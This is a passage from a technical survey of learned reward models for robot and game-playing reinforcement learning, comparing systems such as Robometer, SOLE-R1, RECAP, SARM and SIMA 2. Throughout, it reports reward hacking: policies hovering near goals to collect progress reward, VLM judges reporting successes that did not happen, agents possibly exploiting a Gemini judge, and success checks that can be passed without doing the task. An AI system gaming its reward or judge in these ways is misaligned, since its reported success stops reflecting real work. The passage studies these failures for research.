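Liang and colleagues used Robometer to train a robot arm to put a bowl on a table. They again used DSRL, starting from $\pi_0$, a general robot policy. Robometer supplied a reward throughout each episode and determined when it ended, so people only had to reset the scene. The success rate rose from 20% to 85% in about 45 minutes. With RoboReward-4B in the same role, the success rate reached 55%. RoboReward often gave the top score to unrelated actions, such as picking up the wrong object, which ended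 the episode early and rewarded the mistake.

In a second task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. A general VLM split the instruction into two stages, and the robot moved on to the lid when Robometer's output indicated that the corn was in the pot. The success rate rose from 20% to 70%. With RoboReward-4B in place of Robometer, it stayed at 20%, partly because RoboReward-4B often signaled the switch between stages at the wrong time.

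These comparisons put RoboReward at a disadvantage because Lee and colleagues designed it to score complete episodes and used the larger model in their own robot trials. But a system that runs without a person watching must detect when a task is finished, and RoboReward did this poorly.

Robometer can also adapt to a particular set of robots. Liang and colleagues trained it further on RoboFAC, a collection of 11,000 robot successes, failures and corrections, using a method that needs only one graphics card. Its tau there rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The original VLM, without Robometer's earlier training on a million episodes, reached only 0.07 after the same training on RoboFAC, so the earlier training still helped.

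### SOLE-R1 and learning from nothing but the score

The policies in the RoboReward and Robometer trials occasionally succeeded before training. Schroeder and colleagues set a harder test for SOLE-R1, which they released in March 2026. The robot starts with random movements and learns only from the reward model's scores, without demonstrations, success labels or any adjustment to the task.

SOLE-R1 has 8 billion parameters and reasons in words before it gives a score. Its input consists of the instruction, the first frame, the most recent frames and its own previous score. It describes what has changed, whether the change helped and what the robot still has to do. It then outputs a progress score $p_t$ between −100 and 100, which becomes the reward:

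$$r_t=\psi\,\mathrm{clip}(p_t,-c,c)$$

Here $c$ limits extreme scores and $\psi$ sets the overall size of the reward. The agent receives a reward at every step for its level of progress, so it could accumulate reward by hovering near the goal, as in the drawer example earlier. Schroeder and colleagues also tried potential-based shaping but found that the plain score was sufficient.

The reward model's training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to reproduce about 4 million written explanations, of which 1.2 million describe progress in 41,000 robot videos and the rest teach general reasoning about space and time. The score is only a small part of each answer, so this stage puts little weight on getting it right. The second stage therefore used reinforcement learning to reward the model for accurate scores. Policies trained with the finished model succeeded more often than those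 trained with the first-stage version.

The test covered 40 tasks in four simulated benchmarks and on a physical robot. With SOLE-R1, the robot reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. Robometer, RoboReward and an earlier progress model called ReWiND had almost no success outside one benchmark, Meta-World, where they exceeded 40% on four tasks. The simulated results average three training runs, but each physical result comes from a single run. The general models tested are no longer the newest.

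### Two ways for a reward to fail

Schroeder and colleagues compared each model's progress scores with the robot's real progress. GPT-5 and the Gemini models failed mostly through reward hacking, where the score is high but the robot makes little real progress. SOLE-R1's failures more often combined a low score with little real progress. Those scores correctly indicated that the robot wasn't succeeding, but they were too flat or noisy to guide it towards better behaviour. They call these failures "signal-limited". A developer can notice them more easily than reward hacking because the reward stays low, whereas a hacked reward suggests success and the failure is only apparent from watching the robot.

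They also reviewed 100 episodes by hand and recorded the main error in each failure:

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Could not tell the object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Relied on appearances, such as a gripper near a handle | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Reported a success that didn't happen | 9% | 42% | 38% |
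| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

The 100 episodes were spread across all the methods, so the percentages are rough. In one example of GPT-5's most common error, the gripper blocks the view of an object, and the model interprets this as the gripper lifting it.

When SOLE-R1 was trained without the written reasoning, its scores became flatter and noisier, and more failures were signal-limited. When it was trained without the random actions in simulation, reward hacking increased substantially, even though the training data still included reversed videos. Policies learned to hover near objects or line up with them, because the model scored these positions as progress. This ablation is stronger evidence about synthetic failures than RoboReward's, because it measures what policies learned from the reward. It suggests that reversed videos are not enough, and that a reward model also needs examples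 of robots failing in physically realistic ways.

SOLE-R1 was less effective at steering an already trained policy. In a cluttered simulated scene with an ambiguous instruction, success at reaching a particular goal rose from 2% to a median of 12%. A sparse reward failed completely in this test.

### Unfamiliar robots and scenes

If a reward model works only on the robots in its training data, developers have to collect new data for each robot. The evidence on whether reward models work on other robots is mixed. RoboReward's accuracy varies widely even among recordings from datasets it trained on. The larger model's error was 0.10 on one group of recordings and 1.39 on another, which showed a pair of arms handling towels. The two groups with the highest error had fewer than 170 training examples each, but the model did fairly well on another group with only 97, so the amount of data does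 not fully explain the difference.

Robometer and SOLE-R1 both trained policies on robots that were not in the reward models' training data. Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on an SO-101 arm, using a fixed mixture of good and clumsy recordings. Averaged over two tasks, the policies succeeded 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative reward. SOLE-R1 worked with a wheeled Fetch robot in simulation and with camera angles that were not in its training data.

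Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, report a smaller benefit. They trained three separate models from the same VLM. One judges which of two frames is closer to the goal, one estimates progress in steps of 10%, and one decides whether the task is complete. The labels come from the order of frames in videos from 24 datasets. They then used each model to improve a policy on simulated ManiSkill tasks that were not in the training data:

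| Reward | Success |
|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 55.6% |
| Progress model | 58.9% |
| Completion model | 57.0% |
| Comparison model | 56.6% |
| Sum of all three | 55.3% |
| Robometer, 4 billion parameters | 57.4% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 53.4% |
| The simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between repeated evaluations of the same policy, and each figure comes from one training run, so the results do not reliably show which reward model is best. The sum of the three rewards did worse than any one of them alone. Training barely improved the completion model's accuracy, from 69.2% to 69.4%.

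The results were clearer on physical robots, where training made the progress scores more dependable across tasks, though not better on every task. Wu and colleagues used the scores to choose which of 60 recorded attempts a policy should imitate. For opening a drawer, success rose from 28 to 37 out of 60 trials with the trained model's scores, but fell to 11 with the original VLM's. For pulling a tissue out of a box, success rose from 5 to 53 with the trained model's scores and to 57 with the original VLM's.

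Chen tested the question most directly with RoboJev-27B, an open model released in October 2026. It takes ten frames, plus the final frame from any other cameras, and outputs the probability that the task succeeded. Its 52,598 training episodes include real failures, shortened videos and videos with the wrong instruction. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol labelled about a fifth of them, and Chen kept only the labels on which both models were confident and agreed. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected:

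| Model | SO-101 arm, also in the training data | Labs and robots not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| The model it started from | 88.1% | 79.4% |

Training helped on the familiar robot but not on the unfamiliar ones. It might have made the model worse on those if Chen had not added a penalty, on some of the data, for drifting too far from the original model's answers. On the unfamiliar robots, the AUROC was 0.900 for the original model, 0.890 for RoboJev and 0.847 for a version trained without the penalty. RoboJev's probabilities also became less reliable on these robots, so a threshold chosen on one robot may not suit another.

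The accuracy gap between the familiar robot and unfamiliar ones would matter a lot in reinforcement learning. If a policy succeeded in 5% of episodes and the model were equally accurate on successes and failures, about half of the episodes it rewarded would be real successes on the familiar robot, but only about one in six on the unfamiliar ones. Chen has not tested RoboJev as a reward for training a policy.

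### Long tasks and memory

Most of these models have been tested on short tasks, and Lee and colleagues leave longer ones to future work. Robometer uses only eight frames, spread from the start of the episode to the present. In a ten-minute task, these would end up almost a minute and a half apart, and could easily miss a step needed to interpret the current image, such as the robot putting corn in a pot that now has its lid on. Splitting a task into stages helps, but each stage then depends on the model correctly detecting the end of the previous one.

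In October 2026, Wang and colleagues released ReSTEP, a dataset they built for studying this problem, along with the progress model described earlier. In 263 of ReSTEP's 3,156 parcel and medicine-bottle episodes, the robot makes a mistake and recovers. They compared the model, which has a continuously updated memory, with versions given four separate moments instead. On the parcel task, those versions had an average error of 1.49% of the task when the moments covered the last tenth of a second, 1.20% when they covered one second, and 1.14% when they covered three. The model with memory had an average error of 1.10%. Looking further back helped, but the memory itself added little, at least on a task with so few mistakes.

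The method of choosing a score mattered more in the bottle task, which has many more mistakes. Taking the median of the model's estimates gave an average error of 6.0%. Choosing the plausible level closest to the previous score reduced this to 3.3%, because the score no longer jumped between stages that look alike. SARM, an earlier model that also uses stage labels, had an error of 3.5%. It was slightly better at putting moments in the right order, but its scores were much less smooth.

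ReSTEP covers only one robot and two tasks. Because every episode ends in success, the results show how well a model tracks mistakes that the robot later corrects, but not how it scores mistakes that ruin the task.

### What the camera misses

Like general models, trained reward models can miss evidence that a camera doesn't show. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer cannot measure contact forces or how firmly a gripper holds an object, so it may not detect a weak grip until the object falls. For SOLE-R1, a latch clicking open or a switch moving a few millimetres may change very few pixels, and the gripper may block the robot's wrist camera.

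Running a large model at every movement is usually too slow, so developers query it less often and fill in the rewards between queries. This can miss a brief contact that starts and ends between two queries. Having the model write out its reasoning can make the gaps longer. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a plain score took about 0.35 seconds, while a comparison with written reasoning took about 7 seconds.

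A judge that scores only the end of an episode still needs to see what happened before it. When Chen gave RoboJev only the last frame, its AUROC on unfamiliar robots fell from 0.890 to 0.776. Chen also had one person label 200 videos from public robot datasets, and that person found the result too ambiguous to call in 65 of them. RoboJev judged 93% of the others correctly, but that figure doesn't cover the ambiguous videos. A policy that learns to create ambiguous views could benefit from any errors RoboJev makes on them.

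### Using one demonstration as a scale

Even a clear view does not settle how much each step of a task is worth. Reaching the handle could count as 20% of opening a drawer or as 60%, and the instruction does not say which. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Yuheng*, address this by giving the model a successful demonstration along with the instruction. A person or a program picks several key frames from the demonstration and assigns each a progress value $p_i$, from 0 for the first to 1 for the last. The model compares the current image with these frames and gives each a probability $\pi_i$. Its progress estimate is the average of the values, weighted by these probabilities:

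$$\hat p_t=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\pi_i\,p_i$$

If the current image falls halfway between a frame worth 0.4 and one worth 0.8, the estimate is 0.6. A developer can change the values without retraining the model.

Yuheng's training set is much smaller than Robometer's. It has 16,321 episodes, including failures and clumsy attempts. General AI models labelled them using written rules for each task instead of elapsed time, so the labels can level off or fall. On a benchmark that Liu and colleagues built from unfamiliar tasks, the 27-billion-parameter version did better overall than GPT-6 Astra and all earlier open reward models. The 4-billion-parameter version beat Robometer, which starts from the same VLM. This suggests that careful labels can make up for having much less data, although Yuheng also has the help of a demonstration.

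The demonstration does not have to come from the same robot. A video of a person doing the task can provide the scale for a robot with a simple gripper or a many-fingered hand. But Yuheng scores each image separately, so it cannot distinguish two stages that look the same. It also needs a successful demonstration of every new task.

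## Deriving the reward from demonstrations and the agent's own experience

A recording of a successful attempt can be labeled without human annotation, because the number of steps left until success can be counted at every point. For example, if an arm opened the drawer at step 100, it had 40 steps left at step 60. A model can learn to predict this number from the camera image, and a fall in the prediction can serve as the reward. This method requires recordings of the task, but it doesn't require a general model that can judge any video.

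### Rewarding a fall in the time remaining

Let $d(o_t)$ be the predicted number of steps from observation $o_t$ to success. The reward for an action is

$$r_t=d(o_t)-d(o_{t+1})$$

Suppose the prediction is 40 as the gripper approaches the handle. If it falls to 39, the reward is 1, which matches the demonstrators' average pace. A quicker movement that lowers it from 39 to 36 earns 3. If the gripper then slips and the prediction jumps to 60, the reward is −24. Hovering near the handle earns no reward, because the prediction stays the same.

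The idea of learning such a reward from ordinary video goes back to Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*. Their method, VIP, learns from Ego4D, a large collection of videos of people doing everyday activities. It treats the last frame of a clip as the goal and assigns −1 to every earlier frame, so the value of a frame is minus the discounted number of steps to the goal. VIP doesn't output this number directly. It trains an encoder $\phi$ that turns images into vectors, so that the distance between two vectors reflects the time between the images. With $g$ for an image of the goal, the reward is

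$$r_t=\|\phi(o_t)-\phi(g)\|-\|\phi(o_{t+1})-\phi(g)\|$$

Videos of people are enough to train VIP because the training objective needs only the frames, not the actions that produced them. Without any training on robot data, VIP's reward let a standard planner solve about 30% of the test tasks, and about 45% with a longer search. With other image encoders, longer searches made the results worse because the planner exploited errors in the reward. However, someone has to provide a goal image for each task, such as a photo of the open drawer.

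### Robots that practise with their own predictions

In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) replaced the goal image with an instruction. They trained a 3-billion-parameter VLM on robot demonstrations to predict both the next action and the number of steps left. One copy of the model then practises the task while a frozen copy supplies the reward. The frozen copy also detects success, when its predicted number of steps left falls below a small threshold. The researchers found this more reliable than training the model to give a separate yes-or-no answer.

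With $V=-d$, the reward can be split into two parts:

$$r_t=(1-\gamma)V(o_{t+1})+\bigl[\gamma V(o_{t+1})-V(o_t)\bigr]$$

Only the first part affects which policy is best, because the part in brackets is potential-based shaping. The discount factor is 0.9, so the first part subtracts a tenth of the predicted remaining steps from the agent's reward at every step. The agent therefore does best by moving quickly to states from which the demonstrators would soon have finished. This discourages it from wandering into unfamiliar situations, but it could also discourage a good shortcut through states that the demonstrators handled badly.

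They tested the method on real robot arms that push blocks around a table. After about 20 hours of practice on three or four robots, success rose from about 62% to about 88%. There were only about 3% as many practice episodes as demonstrations available for this type of task. Policies trained on 20% and 80% of the demonstrations had nearly the same success rate before practice, so training on more demonstrations would probably have helped much less than practice did. One person supervised all the robots, returning fallen blocks to the table and making sure the blocks were shuffled regularly.

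Ghasemipour and colleagues then replaced the blocks with an artificial banana, which was not in the demonstrations. Success rose from about 63% to 85% after eight hours on two robots. The policy learned to push the banana at its middle or tips to keep it from spinning. The VLM's earlier training on images and text was important for this kind of transfer. In simulation, reward models without that training led to much smaller improvements, especially when there were few demonstrations.

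The method needed an extra reward in a simulated task that required inserting a peg into a socket, because the cameras could not show whether the peg was fully in. The researchers took this reward from the simulator's own success check. Success rates also sometimes peaked and then fell as training continued. The policy may have begun to exploit errors in the reward, but the researchers did not establish the cause.

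### Learning from failures as well as successes

Ghasemipour and colleagues trained their reward model only on demonstrations. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, also uses the robot's failed attempts. Its training method, RECAP, uses the reward described at the start, with −1 per step and a large penalty for failure. A value function learns to predict the total remaining reward, which in a successful episode is minus the number of steps left.

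The value function is a smaller VLM that outputs probabilities for 201 possible values. These values are scaled separately for each task because some tasks take much longer than others. Amin and colleagues first train the value function on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. After each round of practice, they train it further on all the data collected for the task.

To judge an action, they compare the predictions before and after a stretch of $N$ steps. Ignoring the scaling, and as long as the episode has not ended, the action's advantage is

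$$A_t=V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)-N$$

Suppose the value function predicts 100 steps to success, and 50 steps later it predicts 40. The advantage is $-40+100-50=10$, so the robot is ten steps ahead of the first prediction. If the second prediction is 70 instead, the advantage is −20.

Amin and colleagues convert this number into text. Each training example includes "Advantage: positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, with this text as an input. When the robot runs, the policy always receives the positive version, so it can learn from poor actions without repeating them. Policies trained on the same data with PPO or advantage-weighted regression, two standard ways of training a policy from rewards, completed far fewer tasks per hour.

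People still reset the scene and decide whether each episode succeeded. In some experiments, an expert also takes over when the robot makes a mistake, and the method labels these corrections as positive.

| Task | Practice data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, without corrections | Over 90% success and 50% more items per hour |
| Folding a T-shirt with the collar facing up | Two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections | 97% success |
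| Assembling boxes | Two rounds of 600 attempts, plus 360 with corrections | Twice as many boxes per hour |
| Making espresso and folding varied laundry | Attempts with and without corrections | More than twice as many completed tasks per hour and about half as many failures |

The first two results show that the reward can improve a policy without corrections. In the other tasks, some of the improvement may come from the expert's actions. The box policy became slower after the first round, then improved in the second.

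### Learning a reward from fewer demonstrations

The block-pushing robots had learned from a very large set of demonstrations. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) needed only about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's own workspace, along with about 356,000 existing recordings from Open X-Embodiment. Its reward model predicts what fraction of a demonstration has elapsed, or zero if the video and instruction do not match.

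They introduced partly reversed videos to imitate failures, a method Robometer later adopted. They also give the model the position of only the first frame, so that it can't calculate progress by counting frames.

The robot can then practise a new task from an instruction, without a new demonstration. On eight new simulated tasks, ReWiND reached 79% success, about twice the rate with the best alternative reward. Training with only a bonus for success left the success rate close to zero. On a physical robot with two arms, an hour of practice raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%, but a person had to signal each success and reset the scene. A fixed progress threshold could not replace the person's signal because the range of the model's scores varied between new tasks.

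Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the reward model ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts. The rank correlation was 0.82 for the full model, 0.76 without the Open X-Embodiment recordings, 0.56 without reversed video, and 0.18 without the demonstrations from the robot's own environment. About a hundred local demonstrations therefore mattered more for this test than hundreds of thousands from elsewhere.

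Elapsed time is a poorer label for long tasks. When a robot folds a T-shirt, the time it needs to flatten the shirt varies so much that the same flat shirt can be labelled anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, had people mark where each stage begins and ends. A program then calculates the average share of time $\bar\alpha_k$ that stage $k$ takes across all demonstrations. The progress label is

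$$y_t=P_{k-1}+\bar\alpha_k\,\tau_t$$

where $P_{k-1}$ is the combined share of the earlier stages and $\tau_t$ is the fraction of the current stage that has elapsed. If reaching for a drawer usually takes 40% of the time, gripping 10% and pulling 50%, the label halfway through the pull is 0.75, however long the arm took to find the handle.

This fixes the shirt labels but takes more human work than ReWiND. For T-shirts, Chen and colleagues used 700 annotated demonstrations. They then used SARM's predictions to decide how strongly a policy should imitate each part of 200 hours of recordings, giving more weight to actions that increased progress:

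| How the policy was trained | Folding a flat T-shirt | Folding a crumpled T-shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating all the recordings equally | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Imitating only recordings under two minutes long | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Weighted by ReWiND's reward | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Weighted by SARM's reward | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

Selecting the fastest recordings helped with flat shirts but not with crumpled ones, perhaps because speed is a poor indicator of whether the robot flattened the shirt properly.

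### Reusing stages across tasks

SARM needs new stage labels for every task. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SARM2*, instead trained a model to recognise 21 basic actions that recur across tasks, with an extra category for everything else. A second model uses the recognised action to help predict the time remaining. Its target is

$$-\frac{T-t}{T}=\frac{t}{T}-1$$

so it is the elapsed-time label shifted down by one. On demonstrations of ten tasks, SARM2's mean squared error was 0.020, compared with 0.036 for ReWiND and 0.043 for a version of Robometer adapted to the same tasks. Robometer has about 4 billion parameters and ReWiND about 200 million, so for a known set of tasks a small specialised model can be more accurate than a large general one.

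Chen and colleagues then let robots practise with this reward for three rounds. People annotated about 100 of the robot's own attempts once, and after that the reward model scored new attempts, though an operator still had to reset the scene. Success at folding crumpled shorts rose from 4 to 8 out of 12, and success at cleaning a whiteboard rose from 10 to 18 out of 20. When the only reward was a person's record of whether each attempt succeeded, the robots folded the shorts in 2 out of 12 attempts and cleaned the whiteboard in 11 out of 20.

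### Pauses, retries and undone work

All these methods base at least part of their labels on elapsed time, which increases even when a robot pauses, retries a grasp or drops an object. *UR-VC* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that in an episode of length $T$, the label rises by $H/T$ over any stretch of $H$ steps, so every action gets the same credit, whether it folds the cloth or wrinkles it.

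A model trained on many demonstrations can partly correct this. In the peg task by Ghasemipour and colleagues, the model's predicted time remaining rose after a dropped peg, because the image resembled early moments in other episodes. UR-VC makes the same correction without training a model. For each frame, it finds similar frames in other episodes and averages their time labels, using at most one frame per episode. In 150 episodes of cloth folding, 13.4% of frames were followed by a clear fall in the corrected progress. This figure is an estimate because nobody measured the true progress.

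The correction works only if other episodes contain similar states. If every demonstrator avoided a mistake, their recordings cannot show how much progress it undoes. UR-VC also compares only frames whose time labels differ by at most 0.3, so it cannot fully correct a mistake that undoes most of the task.

*Event2Reward* trains a reward model to recognize setbacks, using about 100,000 recordings of real robots, including failures. GPT-5.6 Sol and human annotators independently marked where progress stalled, fell or recovered. If a robot drops a cup and picks it up again, the model must score the moments in between lower than those before the drop and after the recovery. The annotations don't need to specify how much progress the robot lost. Time labels from normal successes set the overall scale, and the model's predictions serve as the potential for reward shaping.

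After 30 minutes of training on three physical insertion tasks, the average success rate was 60% with Event2Reward, 38% with Robometer and 23% with the task reward alone. On three easier tasks, the rates were 90%, 82% and 67%. All three methods received a separate reward for completing the task, so these gains come from better intermediate feedback.

### Rewards that need no task

An agent can also calculate a reward from its own experience without demonstrations or even a task. One option is to reward novelty. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use a neural network $f$ with fixed random weights. A second network $\hat f$ learns to reproduce its output for the states that the agent visits, and the reward is the remaining error:

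$$r(s)=\|\hat f(s)-f(s)\|^2$$

The prediction error is small for familiar states and large for new ones, so it can serve as a bonus for exploration. Burda and colleagues added this bonus to the score in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game where random play almost never earns points. The agent exceeded average human performance without demonstrations. In a kitchen, the same bonus would reward a robot for opening a drawer for the first time, but also for breaking a plate. The bonus for opening the drawer would also fade as the open drawer became familiar.

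Skill discovery rewards an agent for learning behaviours that differ from each other. In *Diversity is All You Need* (2018), Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues present DIAYN, which gives the agent a randomly chosen skill number $z$ at the start of each episode. Another network, $q$, tries to identify the skill from the states that the agent reaches. The reward is

$$r(s,z)=\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)$$

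where $p(z)$ is the probability of choosing that skill. With ten equally likely skills, the reward is about 2.3 if $q$ identifies the right skill with certainty and 0 if it can only guess. This maximises the mutual information between skills and states, which measures how much a state reveals about the skill. DIAYN also encourages varied actions within each skill. Simulated robots learned to run forwards, run backwards and do flips without any reward for these movements.

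However, states need only be distinguishable, not very different. A robot could earn the full reward by holding its gripper in ten slightly different positions. METRA, which Park, Rybkin and Levine presented in 2023, addresses this by rewarding skills for reaching states that are many steps apart. Each skill $z$ is a direction in a learned space, and the reward is the distance travelled in that direction:

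$$r_t=\bigl(\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\bigr)^{\top}z,\qquad \|\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\|\le 1$$

In the space METRA learns, one step can cover a distance of at most 1, so two states 50 units apart are at least 50 steps apart. Like VIP, METRA relates distance to time, but it doesn't use a goal image. It was the first method of this kind to learn from camera images how to move simulated four-legged and humanoid robots around in varied ways.

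None of these quantities indicates which behaviour people want. METRA rewards movement along $z$ and along $-z$ equally, so closing a drawer can earn as much reward as opening it. Renumbering DIAYN's skills does not change its total reward. More training can produce more distinct or more distant behaviours, but a person or another model still has to select the useful ones.

Later work has therefore added human preferences. *Do's and Don'ts* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) trains a classifier on a few videos of desirable and undesirable behaviour and uses it to adjust METRA's reward. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) lets people choose which parts of a robot's state the skills should vary, such as its position or heading, and adds penalties for unsafe movement. Its skills transferred from simulation to a physical four-legged robot without further training.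 Other systems leave more of the choice to language models, which propose tasks that seem interesting and achievable.

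## Generating tasks and rewards together in virtual worlds

A reward for one task stops helping once the agent has mastered that task. An agent trained with the GRPO algorithm, for example, learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. To keep improving, an agent needs a steady supply of tasks that it can complete only sometimes.

A survival game such as Minecraft offers thousands of possible tasks, but many of them are poor for training. The agent can't smelt iron before it has found any. Picking up the same stick repeatedly teaches it very little. Decorating a hut is hard to reward because a program can't easily tell whether the hut looks good. A person or model has to find tasks that the agent can achieve from its current state, that are useful to learn and that can be checked.

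### Tasks that people suggested

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 agent learned from tasks set by both people and automatic systems. It is a small Gemini model that the SIMA Team first trained mostly on recordings of people playing. In the reinforcement learning that followed, each task had a saved game state to start from, a written instruction, and a verification function, such as a program that checks the screen for a certain message.

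Google contractors supplied most of these tasks. *SIMA 2* describes how they entered a game at a random point, explored the surroundings and suggested several things a player could do from there. The team then ran its verification functions over all its recordings of human play to find moments when a player had completed a goal, and paired each moment with a nearby saved state. It kept only the tasks that a person could finish within a time limit.

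This method produces reliable tasks, because a person has judged each one worth doing or has done it. But it needs recordings and verification functions for every game. The team used it only in the games and research environments they had chosen for training.

### Gemini as task setter and judge

The SIMA Team tested an automatic method in ASKA, a Viking survival game that it had left out of SIMA 2's training. One Gemini model, the task setter, follows the game and gives the agent an instruction that the agent can probably carry out from its current position. The task setter can change the instruction while the agent plays. Developers steer the task setter through its prompt, for example by adding the agent's latest results so that it sets more of the kinds of tasks the agent does badly.

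A second Gemini model watches a video of each attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. Its prompt includes a rubric covering whether the agent completed the task and whether it took unnecessary actions. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts and collects new ones.

The team wrote the rubric by adjusting the prompt until Gemini's scores agreed with people's choices between pairs of attempts in a small set of recordings. This calibrates how Gemini ranks attempts, but not the threshold for success. A judge that gave every failure 60 and every success 90 would agree with people whenever they compared a failure with a success, yet it would count every failure as a success. *SIMA 2* does not report how often the judge accepts a failed attempt.

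### What SIMA 2 learned from its own attempts

The team first used a fixed list of ASKA tasks to test the scoring separately from the task setter. The tasks included gathering berries, extinguishing a campfire, walking up to a rain collector and opening the menu of a workshop hut. At the start, SIMA 2 scored 50 or more on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it passed 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for several hours.

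The team then added the task setter and told it to focus on skills that help a player advance. ASKA's crafting menu looks quite different from the menus in SIMA 2's training games, and the agent struggled with it until the task setter gave it enough practice. People then tested the trained agent by giving it instructions that led it through ASKA's technology tree, the sequence of tools and buildings that a player unlocks. It built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than SIMA 2 did without this practice.

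The last test used Genie 3, a model that generates an interactive video world from a text description or a starting image. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the test tasks, which were set in natural landscapes and included walking to a red mushroom.

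The same Gemini judge that provided the reward also measured most of these gains. A rising score from that judge could mean that the agent was learning the tasks or learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. Gumbsch and colleagues' simulated arm, described earlier, collected more and more reward from a VLM without ever completing its task. SIMA 2's win over the human players is also weaker evidence than it seems, because SIMA 2 had trained on a rubric that penalises unnecessary actions and the players had not.

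The team reports the self-improvement on the fixed tasks only in the judge's scores, although it also had a more independent measure in programs that check ASKA tasks from the text on the screen. It had used these programs to compare SIMA 2 with SIMA 1 and with newcomers to the game, who completed about 32% of a sample of tasks at their first attempt.

The technology tree is the best evidence that the agent learned real skills, because the game itself determines whether a shelter stands. However, people chose each instruction in that test, and *SIMA 2* reports the furthest point the agent reached rather than a success rate over many attempts. The Genie 3 results have no check independent of the judge. Improvement in new landscapes shows that the agent had not just memorised the city scenes, but behaviour that the judge wrongly rewards in a city could be wrongly rewarded in a forest too.

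*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) and *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), two surveys, warn that a task setter guided by the agent's own success can also drift towards tasks the agent already solves. Success then rises although the agent has learned nothing new, so both surveys call for tests on tasks from a separate source. In RALLY, a system covered in the second survey, a model called Alice proposes tasks that a coding agent called Bob has to solve. Practising against Alice raised Bob's success on separate variations of the LIBERO robot tasks by 17.7 percentage points.

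### Having a model write the whole world

Commercial games don't expose their internal state, which is why SIMA 2 needed a video-based judge. A language model that writes the environment can also write the success check, and that check can read any variable in the program. Eureka's language model wrote only the reward, for an environment that people had built. In two later systems, the language model wrote the task and environment too.

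RoboGen (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) starts from a collection of 3D objects and prompts a language model to propose tasks a robot could learn with them. For each task, the model sets up a scene and splits the task into steps. It then chooses a method for each step, either reinforcement learning with a reward it writes or a conventional motion planner.

OMNI-EPIC, which Faldor, Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, also tries to choose a good next task. It keeps an archive of tasks that the agent has learned or failed to learn. A language model reads related entries and proposes a task that should be new, interesting and neither too easy nor too hard. Another language model call writes Python code for the environment, including a function that checks success. A further call compares the result with similar tasks in the archive and rejects it if it adds nothing interesting. Otherwise,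 the agent trains on the task, and the outcome goes into the archive. It is hard to define in code what makes a task interesting, so OMNI-EPIC relies on what the language model has learned from human writing.

A generated task can run without errors and still be impossible to solve. GenSim, another early system, uses GPT-4 to write robot tasks and tests each one for syntax errors, crashes, and whether a scripted demonstration can reach every subgoal. The paper on its successor, GenSim2, reported separately how many tasks ran and how many were solved. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, 94% of GenSim2's tasks and 94% of RoboGen's ran without errors, but only 78% and 58%, respectively, were solved. An unsolved task may be impossible, may have a faulty success check, or may just be too hard for the solver.

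Coding agents can now build much larger environments. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026), they assemble the scenes, configure the physics and the robot, and write several tasks for each simulation. The first versions often contain errors, including unsolvable tasks and incorrect rewards. Separate agents therefore audit each simulation in three rounds, and one of them tries to break it using only actions the robot could perform. The success checks must compute their results from the physical state, without a VLM.

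*EnvDreamer* (2026) offers 20,000 environments in the Unreal game engine with runnable task programs. Policies pretrained in these environments did better on navigation, rearrangement and manipulation tests than policies pretrained in ProcTHOR-10K, an earlier set of generated houses. Results kept improving as the number of environments grew.

### One generated task and its success check

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, had a coding agent write small games for the Roblox platform. In one of them, the player faces red and blue targets and has to shoot all the red ones. The check seems easy to write, but several plausible versions have flaws:

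| A possible success check | What it would wrongly accept |
|---|---|
| The player has hit five targets | Shooting five blue targets |
| No red targets are left | Shooting everything in sight |
| No red targets are left and the player has hit no blue ones | Doing nothing, if the program that lays out the scene happened to place no red targets |
| The same, with at least one red target at the start | Holding down the fire button, if the red targets always appear straight ahead |

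The last version correctly detects that the targets are gone, but its layout lets the agent succeed without looking at the screen or reading the instruction. A policy could therefore earn full reward without learning anything about colours.

The coding agent therefore also writes a second task for the same scene, to shoot all the blue targets, and a scripted player, called the teacher, that reads the target positions directly from the game. Each game then has to pass five automatic tests:

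1. The code compiles, and the two tasks use the same scene.
2. The teacher succeeds in at least 95% of test episodes, which take place in a simplified Python copy of the game.
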